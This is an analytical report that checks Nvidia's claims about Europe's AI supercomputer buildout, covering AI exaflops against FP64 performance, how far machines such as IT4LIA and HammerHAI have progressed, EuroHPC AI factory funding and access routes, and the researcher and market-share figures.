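The number of chips behind the 800 AI exaflops depends on which of these speeds Nvidia added up. Reaching 800 would take 40,000 Blackwell GPUs at 20 petaflops each, the FP4 peak with sparsity, or 80,000 at 10 petaflops. It would take 160,000 at the dense FP8 speed, which is closer to what a GPU can do in training.

Manufacturers tend to advertise the fastest format a chip has, so 40,000 is more plausible than 80,000. But the buildout also includes Hopper GPUs, which are much slower and have no FP4 circuits. JUPITER, for example, has nearly 24,000 Hopper chips and more than 90 AI exaflops. If Nvidia counted JUPITER in the 800 exaflops, which is unclear, the remaining 710 would require 35,500 Blackwell GPUs, for about 59,000 chips in all.

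The conversion also gives a rough idea of how much of the buildout the release doesn't describe. The five named machines have between 12,000 and 14,000 GPUs, depending on the number in Barcelona. If the 800 exaflops are for inference, the rest of the buildout has 559 exaflops, or about 28,000 Blackwell GPUs. If they are for training, the rest has 675 exaflops, or about 67,500 GPUs.

### Peak and sustained speed

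All of these figures are theoretical peaks. The peak is the number of arithmetic circuits multiplied by the operations each can do per tick of the chip's clock and by the number of ticks per second. This assumes that every circuit is busy at every tick. EuroHPC JU describes IT4LIA as having more than 160 exaflops of "peak AI inference performance", and HLRS also uses the word "peak" for HammerHAI. Nvidia wrote "up to" for four of the five machines in its release, but described IT4LIA simply as "delivering" 82 and 164 exaflops.

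Real programs fall short of the peak because circuits wait for data from memory or from other chips. The shortfall depends on the program. Linpack, the test behind the TOP500, is among the programs that come closest to the peak, because it does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. LineShine, the fastest machine in the ranking, reached 80% of its FP64 peak, according to TOP500. The existing GPU partition of MareNostrum 5 reached 70%, or 175.3 of 249.4 petaflops, according to TOP500's *MareNostrum 5 ACC*. On HPCG, a test that imitates scientific programs with heavy memory traffic, the same partition reached 1.15 petaflops, less than 0.5% of its peak.

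AI training usually falls between these extremes. If IT4LIA sustained 40% of its dense peak while training a large model, which would be a good result, it would do about 16 exaflops of useful work in FP8, where its dense peak is 41 exaflops. Many developers still train mostly in 16-bit formats, for which the dense peak is about 20 exaflops and the useful speed would be about 8, a tenth of the 82 in the release.

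Inference can fall even further below the peak. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token a GPU has to read all the model's parameters from memory. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 50 gigabytes in FP4, and a Blackwell GPU reads 8 terabytes a second, so reading them all takes about 6 milliseconds. The calculation needs about 200 billion operations, but the GPU could do about 60 trillion in that time at its dense FP4 peak. With a single user, it would work at about 0.3% of that peak.

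Operators reduce this waste by handling many requests together, so that each pass through the parameters produces a token for every user. In this example, keeping the arithmetic circuits busy would take about 300 simultaneous requests. A popular chatbot easily gets that many, but a research group running its own model on a few GPUs often doesn't, and its users then get little of the advertised speed.

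The HPL-MxP test is closer to AI work than Linpack is. It solves the same kind of equations, but does most of the work with shorter numbers and then refines the answer to full precision. TOP500 reported that the best result in June 2026 was 16.7 exaflops, by El Capitan in California. Nvidia's training figures for IT4LIA and the MareNostrum upgrade are both higher, but they are theoretical peaks rather than measurements, and they don't account for the longer numbers that HPL-MxP needs to reach a precise answer.

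### JUPITER's two speeds

The measures can differ by a factor of more than 90 on a single machine. JUPITER's Linpack result is 1.000 exaflop, but The Decoder's *Blue Lion supercomputer in Munich will use Nvidia's new Vera Rubin architecture* lists its AI computing power as more than 90 exaflops from nearly 24,000 chips, or about 3.75 petaflops per chip.

The higher of JUPITER's two speeds matches the FP8 peak of its Hopper chips with sparsity. Nvidia rates the later version of Blackwell at 15 petaflops of dense FP4 and calls this 7.5 times the speed of a Hopper GPU, which implies 2 petaflops for Hopper. Hopper lacks FP4, so this must be its dense FP8 speed. Sparsity doubles it to 4 petaflops, which gives about 96 exaflops for 24,000 chips. Sparsity therefore accounts for a factor of two in the ninetyfold difference between JUPITER's two speeds. The remaining factor of 45 comes from using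 8-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones and from quoting a peak instead of a test result.

No fixed rate converts one measure into the other. CINECA's Leonardo was due to have 10 exaflops of AI performance in FP16, according to Digitalisation World's *CINECA to build the world's fastest AI supercomputer*. A presentation by CINECA gives its FP64 speed as 250 petaflops, a fortieth of that. For newer hardware, Nvidia publishes both peaks by the rack. The gap has generally widened, though by very different amounts:

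| System | AI speed (exaflops) | FP64 speed (petaflops) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo | 10 (FP16) | 250 | 40 |
| JUPITER | over 90 (FP8) | 1,000 (measured) | over 90 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 1.44 (FP4) | 2.88 | 500 |
| Vera Rubin rack | 7 (no format given) | 5 | 1,400 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 1.44 (FP4) | 0.1 | 14,400 |

The figures for the GB200 rack come from Nvidia, and those for Vera Rubin, the next generation, come from Nvidia's page for the Hamburg conference. Nvidia removed nearly all of the GB300's FP64 capacity, so its rack does FP64 arithmetic at about 1/29 the speed of the GB200 rack, but it is 50% faster in dense FP4.

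The choice of measure can therefore change which of two machines ranks higher. IT4LIA has almost twice JUPITER's AI exaflops, but in FP64 its 8,200 GPUs, at 40 teraflops each (a teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop), have a peak of 0.33 exaflops, a third of what JUPITER has achieved in a test. Someone simulating the climate with a conventional program would prefer JUPITER, while a company running a language model would probably prefer IT4LIA.

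### Arguments for and against the measure

The best argument for the AI exaflop is that it describes the work these machines are built for, since neural networks seldom need FP64. A buyer who relied on Linpack would choose the older GB200 over the GB300 and get a slower machine for AI. Linpack can also mislead when used to compare supercomputers of different designs. LineShine scores a fifth higher than El Capitan on Linpack but less than half as high on HPL-MxP, at 7.92 exaflops. TOP500 attributes this to LineShine's lack of dedicated circuits for low-precision arithmetic.

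A peak can also be useful for comparing machines, as long as the chips and formats are the same. IT4LIA's peak is 164 exaflops and HammerHAI's is 15, and IT4LIA is in fact about ten times the size. Operators can also state a peak before a machine is installed, when they can't yet test it.

The measure is much less useful for comparing machines from different generations, because the number format has changed with almost every new chip. Leonardo's AI exaflops were in FP16, JUPITER's were in FP8 and IT4LIA's inference exaflops are in FP4. On the published figures, IT4LIA is 16 times as fast as Leonardo. In FP16 with sparsity, which Leonardo's figure also seems to assume, IT4LIA has 41 exaflops and is only four times as fast. The other factor of four comes from the shorter format. Users whose models work well in FP4 get some of that extra speed, but those who train in FP16 get none.

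The same effect appears in the plans for a single machine. CINECA's presentation lists a future AI factory in Bologna, presumably the system that became IT4LIA, with more than 50 exaflops in FP8. EuroHPC later announced more than 160 exaflops for inference. In FP8 with sparsity, the increase is from 50 to 82 exaflops, or about 60%, although the announced figures differ by a factor of about three. CINECA's slide gives the format next to the number for every AI system, and doing the same would have removed most of the ambiguity in Nvidia's release.

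Nvidia also benefits from the choice of measure. It calculates that its systems in the TOP500 have more than twice the AI training speed of all the others combined, and nearly three times the inference speed, but it doesn't name the number formats. On Linpack, Nvidia loses this lead among the ten fastest machines, where AMD's processors provide more than 40% of the combined speed, according to TOP500. The two comparisons cover different groups of computers, so they don't contradict each other. Nvidia has put most of its recent effort into short number formats, so it has an obvious reason to measure speed in them. Its rivals' chips may well look better by a measure that excludes sparsity or formats shorter than FP8.

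## In development, announced, deployed: how far the machines have got

Nvidia's figure of 800 AI exaflops covers computers "deployed or announced", and it describes the 35 supercomputers as "in development". A public supercomputer can take two years from first official notice to first users, and each of these terms describes only part of that process. On the day of the release, JUPITER was the only one of the six machines Nvidia had identified that was certainly running. Nvidia described the Barcelona upgrade, HammerHAI and Mimer in the future tense. Bavaria's science minister said the state was "currently building" Blue Swan's computers in Erlangen, and EuroHPC had signed the contract for IT4LIA only two months earlier.

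### The stages of a public supercomputer

EuroHPC first chooses a site for each machine from among the computing centres that apply to host it with their governments' backing. At that point, the winning centre has a building, or plans for one, and promised funding, but no supplier.

In the tender, the buyer publishes its technical requirements and companies bid. The contract then fixes the supplier, the design, the price and usually the timetable. Until the buyer chooses a bid, nobody can be sure whose chips the machine will use, unless only one maker's chips meet the requirements.

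After delivery, the builder connects the racks to power, cooling and the network. The supplier then has to show in acceptance tests that the machine reaches the speeds in the contract and runs for an agreed period without too many failures. Buyers often hold back part of the price until it passes. Some of the thousands of new GPUs and cables are bound to be faulty, and many of these fail in the first weeks. After the tests, a small group of users tries real programs on the machine before the centre opens it to everyone.

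| Stage | What exists at the end of it | "Announced" | "In development" | "Deployed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of site | A host and promised funding | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Tender | Technical requirements and bids | Yes | Loosely | No |
| Contract | A supplier, a design and a price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delivery | Hardware in the building | Yes | Yes | Only in the sense of "installed" |
| Acceptance tests | A machine that meets the contract | Yes | No longer | Yes |
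| First users | A working service | Yes | No | Yes |

"Announced" applies to a machine from the first stage onwards, so it is a poor guide to progress. The same machine can also be announced several times, as HammerHAI was when EuroHPC chose its site, when EuroHPC signed the contract and when Nvidia listed it. The site was chosen in 2024, too early to count as "since last year", but the contract was signed three months before Nvidia's release and falls within that period.

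A machine is "in development" from the contract until it passes its tests. Nvidia used the term more broadly, applying it to JUPITER, which had already been through every stage.

"Deployed" should mean that a machine is installed and working, but EuroHPC often uses "deploy" for machines that are not yet installed. In March, EuroHPC JU headlined its HammerHAI news "Signs Contract to Deploy AI Supercomputer HammerHAI". Stuttgart had none of the hardware at the time.

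An AI factory can also open long before its supercomputer arrives. In December 2024 CINECA reported that the first European AI factories were "set to be deployed across Europe next year". HammerHAI, IT4LIA and the Luxembourg factory did begin helping companies in April 2025, using computers that the centres or their partners already had. But none of the three had a contract for its new machine by the end of that year.

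### From site to contract

EuroHPC chose the sites for these three factories in the same month, so their progress is easy to compare. The dates for Luxembourg's machine, MeluXina-AI, come from EuroHPC JU (2026).

| Step | HammerHAI | IT4LIA | MeluXina-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site chosen | December 2024 | December 2024 | December 2024 |
| Tender launched | April 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 |
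| Contract signed | 16 March 2026 | 22 April 2026 | 22 July 2026 |
| Delivery or installation | Due April to June 2026 | No date given | Due to start in autumn 2026 |
| Operation | Due July to December 2026 | No date given | No date given |
| Months from site to contract | 15 | 16 | 19 |

Stuttgart's tender took eleven months, against six in Bologna and five in Luxembourg. It opened six months before Bologna's, but the contract came only five weeks earlier. Stuttgart's HammerHAI was the first standalone AI machine that EuroHPC bought under the AI factories programme, according to HLRS, so the later tenders may have gone faster because EuroHPC could reuse much of the work.

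HammerHAI's schedule was tight after the contract. HPE had until the end of June to deliver the hardware, a deadline eight days after Nvidia published its release. In November, Faye (2026) wrote in *Sovereign AI factory in Germany wins startups with no lock-in* that the Stuttgart centre had worked with customers on existing systems "while it waits on the new hardware". The article reported on an interview with the centre's managing director, Bastian Koller, but the quoted words are Faye's. They could mean that the racks had not arrived, which would make delivery nearly five months late, or that they had arrived but were not yet ready for users. Either way, the centre has until the end of December to open the machine on schedule. HLRS expects one small part, the nodes with Axelera's inference chips, in 2027.

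### IT4LIA against its own timetable

EuroHPC's contract announcement for IT4LIA gives no delivery or opening date, but CINECA had published a timetable seven months earlier. *The Italian HPC and AI infrastructure for Science and Innovation* (Bassini, 2025) lists six stages for each of CINECA's planned systems: technical specifications, tender, contract, implementation, preproduction and production. The row for the AI factory has only five dates, from September 2025 to November 2026.

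The missing date is most likely the one for the specifications, which CINECA had probably finished by then. INNOVATE, another machine in the table, has all six dates, and its last four are five, three and two months apart. The AI factory's last four dates have the same gaps, which supports this reading.

| Stage | Planned in September 2025 | Actual date, or projection from the contract |
|---|---|---|
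| Tender | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Contract | January 2026 | April 2026 |
| Implementation | June 2026 | September 2026 (projection) |
| Preproduction | September 2026 | December 2026 (projection) |
| Production | November 2026 | February 2027 (projection) |

The tender started a month late and the contract came three months late. If the remaining stages take as long as CINECA planned, users will get the machine in February 2027. Those stages could take longer, because the system EuroHPC ordered is faster than the one in the presentation, and more racks usually take more time to install and test. But CINECA may have made up some of the delay.

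In June 2026, Nvidia described IT4LIA as "delivering" 82 and 164 exaflops. Under the original plan, the machine would have been in its implementation stage then. Given the later contract, most of its hardware had probably not yet arrived.

### Where the five machines stand in December 2026

For HammerHAI there is a report from November, but the last confirmed state of the other four dates from June or earlier.

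| Machine | Last confirmed state | Date of that information | Open to users in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HammerHAI | Contract signed, centre waiting for the new hardware | November 2026 | Not by 21 November |
| IT4LIA | Contract signed | April 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| MareNostrum 5 AI upgrade | Planned, with Nvidia using the future tense | June 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Blue Swan | Under construction in Erlangen | June 2026 | Unconfirmed |
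| Mimer | Planned, with Nvidia using the future tense | June 2026 | Unconfirmed |

The four unconfirmed machines are not necessarily late, and any of them may have received its hardware or even opened since June. EuroHPC has signed contracts for the Barcelona upgrade and Mimer, so both are at least "in development" in the strict sense.

Blue Swan's progress is harder to follow because it has two sites, and one could open before the other. The Erlangen centre had four entries in the June TOP500, according to NHR@FAU's *ISC Top 500 2026* (2026). These were the two parts of its newest machine, Helma, and the older Alex and Fritz. Blue Swan was not among them, which fits the minister's description of it as under construction.

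### Machines further ahead and further behind

DAEDALUS in Greece and Arrhenius in Sweden were much further along than these five in June. Both entered the TOP500 the day after Nvidia's announcement, DAEDALUS in 31st place with 85.69 petaflops on the Linpack benchmark and Arrhenius in 42nd with 66.82. Researchers elsewhere in Europe could already apply to use Arrhenius. DAEDALUS was not yet fully available, but EuroHPC JU expected it to be "shortly".

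Opening ceremonies are an even poorer guide to how far a machine has got. EuroHPC JU inaugurated Arrhenius on 8 September, more than two months after inviting applications (EuroHPC JU, 2026). DAEDALUS runs on Hopper chips, so it could also be one of the 35, which would add Greece to the countries with a plausible candidate.

The tender for MeluXina-AI was still under way on 22 June. If Nvidia counted MeluXina-AI, "in development" includes at least one machine whose buyer had not yet signed with a supplier.

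Blue Lion, the machine near Munich that will use Rubin chips, is due in 2027. NVIDIA expected manufacturers to start offering Rubin systems with four-GPU boards in the last quarter of 2026. E4 was due to start installing Blackwell boards in Luxembourg at about the same time, so MeluXina-AI's chips may be a generation old soon after it opens. Slow procurement creates this risk, because a centre that waits 19 months for a contract either buys an ageing design or spends more time reconsidering which chips to use.

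EuroHPC JU's count also includes machines at different stages. It says it "has procured" twelve supercomputers "located across Europe", but that one of them, Alice Recoque in France, will not arrive until 2027.

### What the TOP500 can show

TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems worldwide in its November ranking, the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". The ten fastest machines were the same as in June, though the minimum speeds needed for the lower ranks rose. If dozens of European supercomputers had opened in the second half of 2026, some of them should have appeared in the ranking.

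At least one of the 27 new systems worldwide on November's TOP500 list, LISA in Bologna, is European. The total for Europe is unconfirmed, and TOP500's summary does not break down the new systems by country. Even if all 27 were European and had Nvidia chips, they would be eight short of 35. For most of the 35 to have joined the list in November, they would have to make up at least 18 of the 27 new systems, or two-thirds.

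The unchanged top ten is much weaker evidence, because all five machines could be running today without changing it. IT4LIA, the largest of the five, has GPUs with a combined FP64 peak of about 328 petaflops, while the tenth-place machine, Alps in Switzerland, was measured at 434.9. If IT4LIA reached 70% to 80% of its peak, as large machines often do, it would have placed between 12th and 16th in June.

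A machine may be running even if it is absent from the full Top500 list. The ranking covers only machines that "happened to submit" Linpack results, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). A Linpack run occupies the whole computer, often for hours, and engineers may spend days tuning it first. A centre whose users train neural networks gains little from the result. A machine that starts up after the autumn deadline cannot appear on the list until the following June.

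Some AI computers are too slow in FP64 to qualify for the TOP500. On 2 December 2026 the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam put a GB300 rack with 72 GPUs into service for its students and researchers, according to APA-OTS's *Hasso-Plattner-Institut nimmt neuen KI-Hochleistungsrechner in Betrieb* (2026). Such a rack has an FP64 peak of 0.1 petaflops. KAIROS, a small French machine in the June ranking, reached about 3 petaflops on Linpack. The institute would need about 30 racks to match that, although a single rack is a substantial machine for AI research. Nvidia has not named the Potsdam computer as one of the 35, but a similar one could be among them without ever appearing in the TOP500.

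This matters less for the five named machines. Mimer, the smallest, has an FP64 peak of about 16 petaflops and would easily qualify. The Barcelona upgrade could rank lower than its size suggests, depending on how much of it is made up of GB300 racks.

### Was it Europe's largest one-year expansion?

Nvidia wrote that the 35 systems "represent Europe's largest one-year expansion of supercomputers". Most of them were not finished, so Nvidia was comparing a plan with the results of earlier years. It also counted machines in development as if they had been added in one year.

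The number of machines in development depends on how many projects start each year and how long each takes. If "in development" begins with the choice of a site, a machine such as HammerHAI spends about two years in development, and 35 machines in progress would mean about 18 new ones a year. If it begins with the contract and lasts nine months, 35 would mean about 47 new ones a year.

*TOP500 June 2026* (2026) lists about 154 machines in Europe and 162 in the United States. Machines can stay on the list for years. Alex, in Erlangen, began operating in June 2022 and still ranked 351st four years later. If the average stay is six years, Europe needs about 26 new machines a year to keep its total steady. Eighteen in a year would be too few for that, though 47 would be exceptional. The comparison is rough, because the 154 include machines without Nvidia chips and some of the 35 may be too small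 to rank.

EuroHPC's purchases are easier to check, though they cover only part of the market. Its twelve supercomputers are the eleven in the June ranking plus Alice Recoque, and don't include the new AI factory machines. It signed the contracts for those twelve between 2020 and 2025, then signed six AI factory contracts in 2026. This supports the impression Nvidia gives of a fast expansion. But EuroHPC buys in rounds, and 2020 was also a busy year, with contracts for LUMI, Leonardo and several smaller machines. The six contracts of 2026 also include LUMI-AI, which will use AMD chips.

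How much capacity the machines would add depends on the number format. In FP64, the GPUs of all five named machines would have a combined peak of a little over half an exaflop at most, and less if Barcelona installs many GB300 racks. That is less than half the 1.226-exaflop peak of JUPITER alone, which in November 2025 became the first machine outside the United States to reach an exaflop on the TOP500 list, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025).

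They would also add less computing power than HPC7, a supercomputer that the Italian energy company Eni built with AMD processors. TOP500 reported that HPC7 entered its ranking in June in sixth place, with 571.5 petaflops. It was the largest new European machine on that list, but Nvidia's count excludes it because it covers only Nvidia systems.

In AI exaflops the order is reversed, with Nvidia's training figures for the five adding up to about 125, against a little over 90 for JUPITER. JUPITER is one of the 35, so Nvidia may have included its speed in the expansion. If so, a single machine finished months before the announcement would account for a large part of the growth.

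The 29 machines that Nvidia did not identify could change any of these comparisons, so the claim may be true by more than one measure. It is very probably true by AI exaflops, but that is easy to achieve, because when capacity grows by a similar percentage each year, every year's addition is larger than the last. A total of 100 that grows by half every year gains 50 in the first year and 75 in the second. Shorter number formats raise the later totals further.

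## AI factories: who owns the machines, who pays and who may use them

Four of the five machines Nvidia described are part of the EU's AI factory programme, in which EuroHPC and national governments buy computers together and let researchers and small companies use them for free. The fifth, Blue Swan, is a Bavarian project. The programme's rules determine who gets time on the other four. Its records can also help test Nvidia's claims about 3 million researchers and over 90% of the buildout.

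### What the EU means by an AI factory

An AI factory is an organisation that has an AI-optimised supercomputer, collections of data, advisers and a training programme. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026), AI factories offer computing and support to companies and scientists.

IT4LIA in Bologna is a typical AI factory. According to EuroHPC JU, its services include catalogues of datasets, ready-made programming environments and pre-trained models. Its staff will check users' models for bias and security flaws and advise on the EU's AI Act. The factory plans to fund up to 30 proofs of concept a year, so that small companies can test whether an idea works before investing in it. It will also offer courses, hackathons and funded internships.

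The IT4LIA factory in Bologna also has more than one computer. EuroHPC expects it to have over 20,000 GPUs across the new machine, the older Leonardo, Leonardo's LISA upgrade and a cloud system called GAIA. In its release, Nvidia describes IT4LIA as "an AI factory with over 8,000 GPUs", counting only the new machine. That fits Nvidia's broader use of the term "AI factory", which includes private data centres that only their owners can use.

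| | Owner | Who may use it | Price to users | How long they can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI factory (EU) | EuroHPC owns the main computer | Firms and researchers with a successful application | Free | Up to a year per grant |
| AI factory (Nvidia) | Anyone | Whoever the owner chooses | Up to the owner | Up to the owner |
| Commercial cloud | A company | Anyone who pays | By the hour or by contract | As long as they pay |
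| Traditional research supercomputer | Usually a public body | Mostly scientists, after peer review | Usually free | Often a year per grant |

There is no sharp distinction between an AI factory and a traditional supercomputer. JUPITER in Germany, DAEDALUS in Greece and Alice Recoque in France are general scientific machines, and EuroHPC has made each the centre of an AI factory. This mainly changes the services around the computer and who may apply to use it.

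### EuroHPC, its factories and its antennas

The EU set up EuroHPC in 2018 and based it in Luxembourg. EuroHPC's board consists of the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members, according to *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (EuroHPC JU, 2026). EuroHPC buys and runs supercomputers, awards time on them and funds research into European chips and software. A 2026 regulation extended its work to AI gigafactories, which are much larger, industry-led data centres.

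The EU first chose 13 AI factories and added six in October 2025, according to *The European Union's AI Factories*, an analysis by the think tank interface. The 19 factories are in 16 countries, with two each in Germany, Spain and Poland. Fifteen will get a new computer, and Barcelona will get an upgrade of MareNostrum 5. The other three use JUPITER, DAEDALUS and Alice Recoque.

In January 2026 six of the factories, including those in Barcelona, Bologna and Luxembourg, were giving users time on older machines until the new ones arrived. Ten more, including HammerHAI and Mimer, listed only an upcoming system. The European Commission expects most of the 19 factories to be operational by the end of 2026, though a factory could be operational before its new computer is running.

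EuroHPC's January slides describe the factories as a joint effort of 23 European countries, the same number Nvidia gives without explanation. Only 16 countries host a factory, so EuroHPC must also be counting partners. The partners EuroHPC names for Barcelona and Finland add Portugal, Türkiye, Denmark, Estonia and Norway, bringing the total to 21. The other two are presumably partners in other factories. If Nvidia took its number from EuroHPC, seven of the 23 countries share in a factory without hosting one. But the match could be a coincidence, because Nvidia's 35 machines include some outside the programme.

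Thirteen more countries each have an AI factory antenna, a national support centre without a large AI computer of its own. Its staff help local companies and researchers, who work remotely on a partner factory's computer. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists Greece as the partner for Malta and Cyprus, for example, and HammerHAI in Stuttgart as the partner for the United Kingdom. Switzerland has three partners, in Finland, Italy and Sweden.

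The EU is contributing about €55 million to the antennas and the participating states are matching it, according to AIwire's *EuroHPC JU Selects AI Factory Antennas to Broaden AI Factories Initiative* (2025). Together that comes to roughly €8.5 million per antenna, less than a third of the price of Mimer, the smallest of the named machines. But an antenna adds no computing power, so its users compete for time with everyone else who applies to the partner factory.

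### How governments divide the cost and the time

The MareNostrum 5 upgrade costs about €129 million. EuroHPC JU says it pays half from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU budget for digital technology, and that Spain, Portugal and Türkiye pay the rest. Romania also belongs to the Barcelona factory, but EuroHPC JU does not name it among the countries paying for the upgrade.

EuroHPC and the Barcelona partners allocate computing time in proportion to what each side invested. Operators can track each side's use in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) without dividing the hardware. If the upgrade has about 2,000 GPUs, which is one reading of Nvidia's figures, it provides 17.5 million GPU-hours a year, of which EuroHPC can award about 8.8 million.

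EuroHPC's half is open to applicants from all over Europe, while the partners decide how to use theirs. A Croatian start-up can therefore apply to use only EuroHPC's share of the Barcelona machine. A Portuguese start-up can apply for that too, and may also get access through Portugal's share.

A small country can get more computing capacity from a share of a large machine than from a machine of its own. Norway is putting €20.4 million, about 5% of the total budget, into LUMI-AI, the new Finnish system. This share will give Norwegian users more computing and storage capacity than Olivia, their most powerful national machine, according to *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) by Sigma2, which runs Norway's national computing infrastructure.

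EuroHPC has sometimes paid less than half. It contributed €240 million (47%) of the €510 million for its first generation of machines, and 35% of the cost of its mid-range machines and upgrades. It also pays 50% of the running costs for the largest systems and 35% for the mid-range ones. This helps host countries, which have to keep paying for a machine for years after the purchase.

Paying for a machine, owning it and running it are separate roles. According to EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed for Alice Recoque, Europe's New Exascale Supercomputer* (2025), EuroHPC will own Alice Recoque and pay half its cost, and France, the Netherlands and Greece will pay the other half. The French agency GENCI manages the project, and CEA, France's atomic energy commission, will operate the computer at its centre near Paris. EuroHPC also owns Mimer, which NAISS will run at Linköping University.

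According to EuroHPC's March slides, €2.6 billion had been mobilised for the factories and antennas. The six factory machines under contract by the end of August 2026 account for about €970 million. Some of the rest is for services and antennas, but ten of the sixteen planned new or upgraded systems had no contract by then, so a large part of the hardware spending was still to come.

Blue Swan is outside this system. EuroHPC does not list it as an AI factory or as one of its supercomputers, and the machines are for Bavaria's own foundation model. The state can decide who uses them and does not have to reserve half the time for applicants from other countries. Others may still be able to use the finished model, since Nvidia describes the planned models as open. The national and university machines on Nvidia's list also have their own rules, so EuroHPC's offer of free access to Europeans does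 not cover all 35.

### How a start-up gets computing time

A company first has to check that it is eligible. The industrial calls are open only to applicants from industry and are meant mainly for start-ups and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). According to Adra (2025), an association for AI, data and robotics, companies outside the EU are also eligible if their country is associated with one of the EU's main research or digital programmes. A company that isn't sure what it needs can ask its nearest factory or antenna for advice.

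A company new to the AI factories would start with the Playground call. It chooses one computer and sends in a short application. Staff check that the company is eligible and that the project suits the machine, but they don't rank the project against others. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) promises a decision within two working days. Access lasts one to three months, and the factory helps the company get its first programs running.

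The next step up is Fast Lane, for companies that already know how to use a supercomputer. It offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most three months, with approval in four working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. That is enough to run about 23 GPUs continuously for three months. Blackwell GPUs running at 40% of their dense 16-bit peak would perform about 1.8 × 10^23 operations in those GPU-hours. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a company could train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion tokens. The older GPUs that many factories still use would perform far fewer operations in the same number of hours.

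IT4LIA costs €0.69 per GPU-hour to buy and maintain, and Mimer costs €1.42. A grant of 50,000 GPU-hours would therefore cost the public about €35,000 on IT4LIA or €71,000 on Mimer, before electricity and staff. EuroHPC's half of IT4LIA could supply about 700 such grants a year if the machine never stopped.

Companies that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours apply for Large Scale access, which lasts up to a year. These projects compete on merit in evaluations held after each of two monthly cut-off dates, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories*. Winners of certain awards from the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for young technology companies, skip the evaluation and get priority.

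The computing time is free, but companies receive no cash with it. They have to find money for staff and data elsewhere, according to Granted AI, a grants database. Users must also credit EuroHPC in related publications, help with publicity events and write a final report. For a company with two engineers, paying them to move its software to a supercomputer may well be the largest expense.

According to Adra's slides from June 2025, industrial innovation can use at most 30% of EuroHPC's overall share of computing time. On a machine where EuroHPC has half the time, that would be 15% of the total. Companies may get a larger part of the new factory machines, because the contracts for them are newer than the slides and EuroHPC describes the machines as "primarily designed" for start-ups and SMEs. The national partners can also give companies time from their own half.

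### How a university group gets computing time

A university group can't use the three industrial calls. If it works on AI, it would normally apply to the call described in EuroHPC JU's *AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects*. Public authorities and companies can also apply to this call. Experts judge each proposal on its excellence, its innovation and impact, and how well the applicants have planned the work. Successful applicants get a fixed amount of computing time for one year, starting within a month of the cut-off date.

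Groups that run conventional simulations use EuroHPC's older calls, and so do AI groups that want to test a machine first. EuroHPC's March slides give these terms:

| Call | Purpose | Length of grant | Cut-off dates | Wait after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Testing how a program performs | 2 or 3 months | Monthly | 2 weeks |
| Development | Writing and improving code | 6 or 12 months | Monthly | 2 weeks |
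| AI and data-intensive | Scientific AI projects | 12 months | "Bimonthly" | 1 month |
| Regular | Large projects | 12 months | Twice a year | 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | The very largest projects | 12 months | Twice a year | 6 months |

If the cut-offs are six months apart, a group that just misses one waits about ten months for computing time under Regular access and about a year under Extreme Scale. A sensible group would use a Development grant in the meantime to get its program ready. Companies can also apply for Regular access, according to *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, but few start-ups could wait that long.

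Many countries qualify. EuroHPC's list of eligible places for its older machines has 44 entries, including Israel, Tunisia and Ukraine. Many groups can also get access through their own government, which distributes the national share of any EuroHPC machine it helped pay for and often has national computers as well.

### Did 3 million researchers get access?

According to its January slides, EuroHPC had awarded 145,161,896 node-hours to 2,334 projects since December 2021. A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer, and EuroHPC's GPU nodes have about four GPUs each. The average project got about 62,000 node-hours, though a few very large grants probably pull the average up.

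These figures show what EuroHPC granted, and projects may use less than their grants, so a utilisation rate can't be calculated from them. The eight systems then in operation had 23,466 nodes, enough to supply about 206 million node-hours a year. Four years of awards total only 70% of that one-year capacity. The machines could still have been heavily used, because several opened partway through the period and national partners allocate roughly half the time. EuroHPC also warns applicants to its AI science call that some parts of the machines may be unavailable "due to high demand".

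Nvidia's figure of 3 million researchers works out to almost 1,300 people for each of EuroHPC's 2,334 projects over four years. Sigma2's *Strong growth and new milestones in 2025 set the course ahead* reports nearly 750 projects and almost 2,400 active users on Norway's national infrastructure, or about three users per project. At that rate, EuroHPC's projects would have had about 7,500 users. Even with ten times as many people per project, the total would be about 75,000.

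EuroHPC's projects are only part of European supercomputing, so a fairer test includes national machines. If Europe outside Russia and its neighbours had as many supercomputer users per head as Norway, a country of about 5.6 million, its roughly 600 million people would include about 260,000 users. This estimate is probably too high, because Norway is rich and has a well-funded national service, but it is still less than a tenth of Nvidia's number.

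Nvidia most likely based the 3 million figure on the size of the research workforce. The EU has roughly two million full-time-equivalent researchers. Counting each part-timer as one person and adding countries such as the United Kingdom, Norway and Türkiye would bring the total to around three million. Almost all of them work in places whose researchers may apply for time on a public supercomputer, so "equipping" them would mean giving them the right to apply. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but no plausible count of users comes close to 3 million.

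The right to apply has some value, because a biologist who has never used a supercomputer can get free time on one if a project needs it. AI is also bringing in users from fields that once did little computing. But the five named machines have about 12,000 GPUs, which shared equally among 3 million researchers would give each only about 36 GPU-hours a year. In practice, most will use none and a small number will use thousands of hours.

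### Does Nvidia have over 90% of the buildout?

The market-share claim depends on which machines count as part of the "AI factory buildout". If the term covers only the contracts EuroHPC had signed specifically for AI factory machines by 22 June 2026, Nvidia had all four. But the French AI factory depends on Alice Recoque, which EuroHPC ordered in November 2025 with AMD's MI430X GPUs. One can argue for leaving it out because EuroHPC bought it under a separate programme for very large scientific computers. However, EuroHPC's own announcement places it "at the heart of" the French AI factory.

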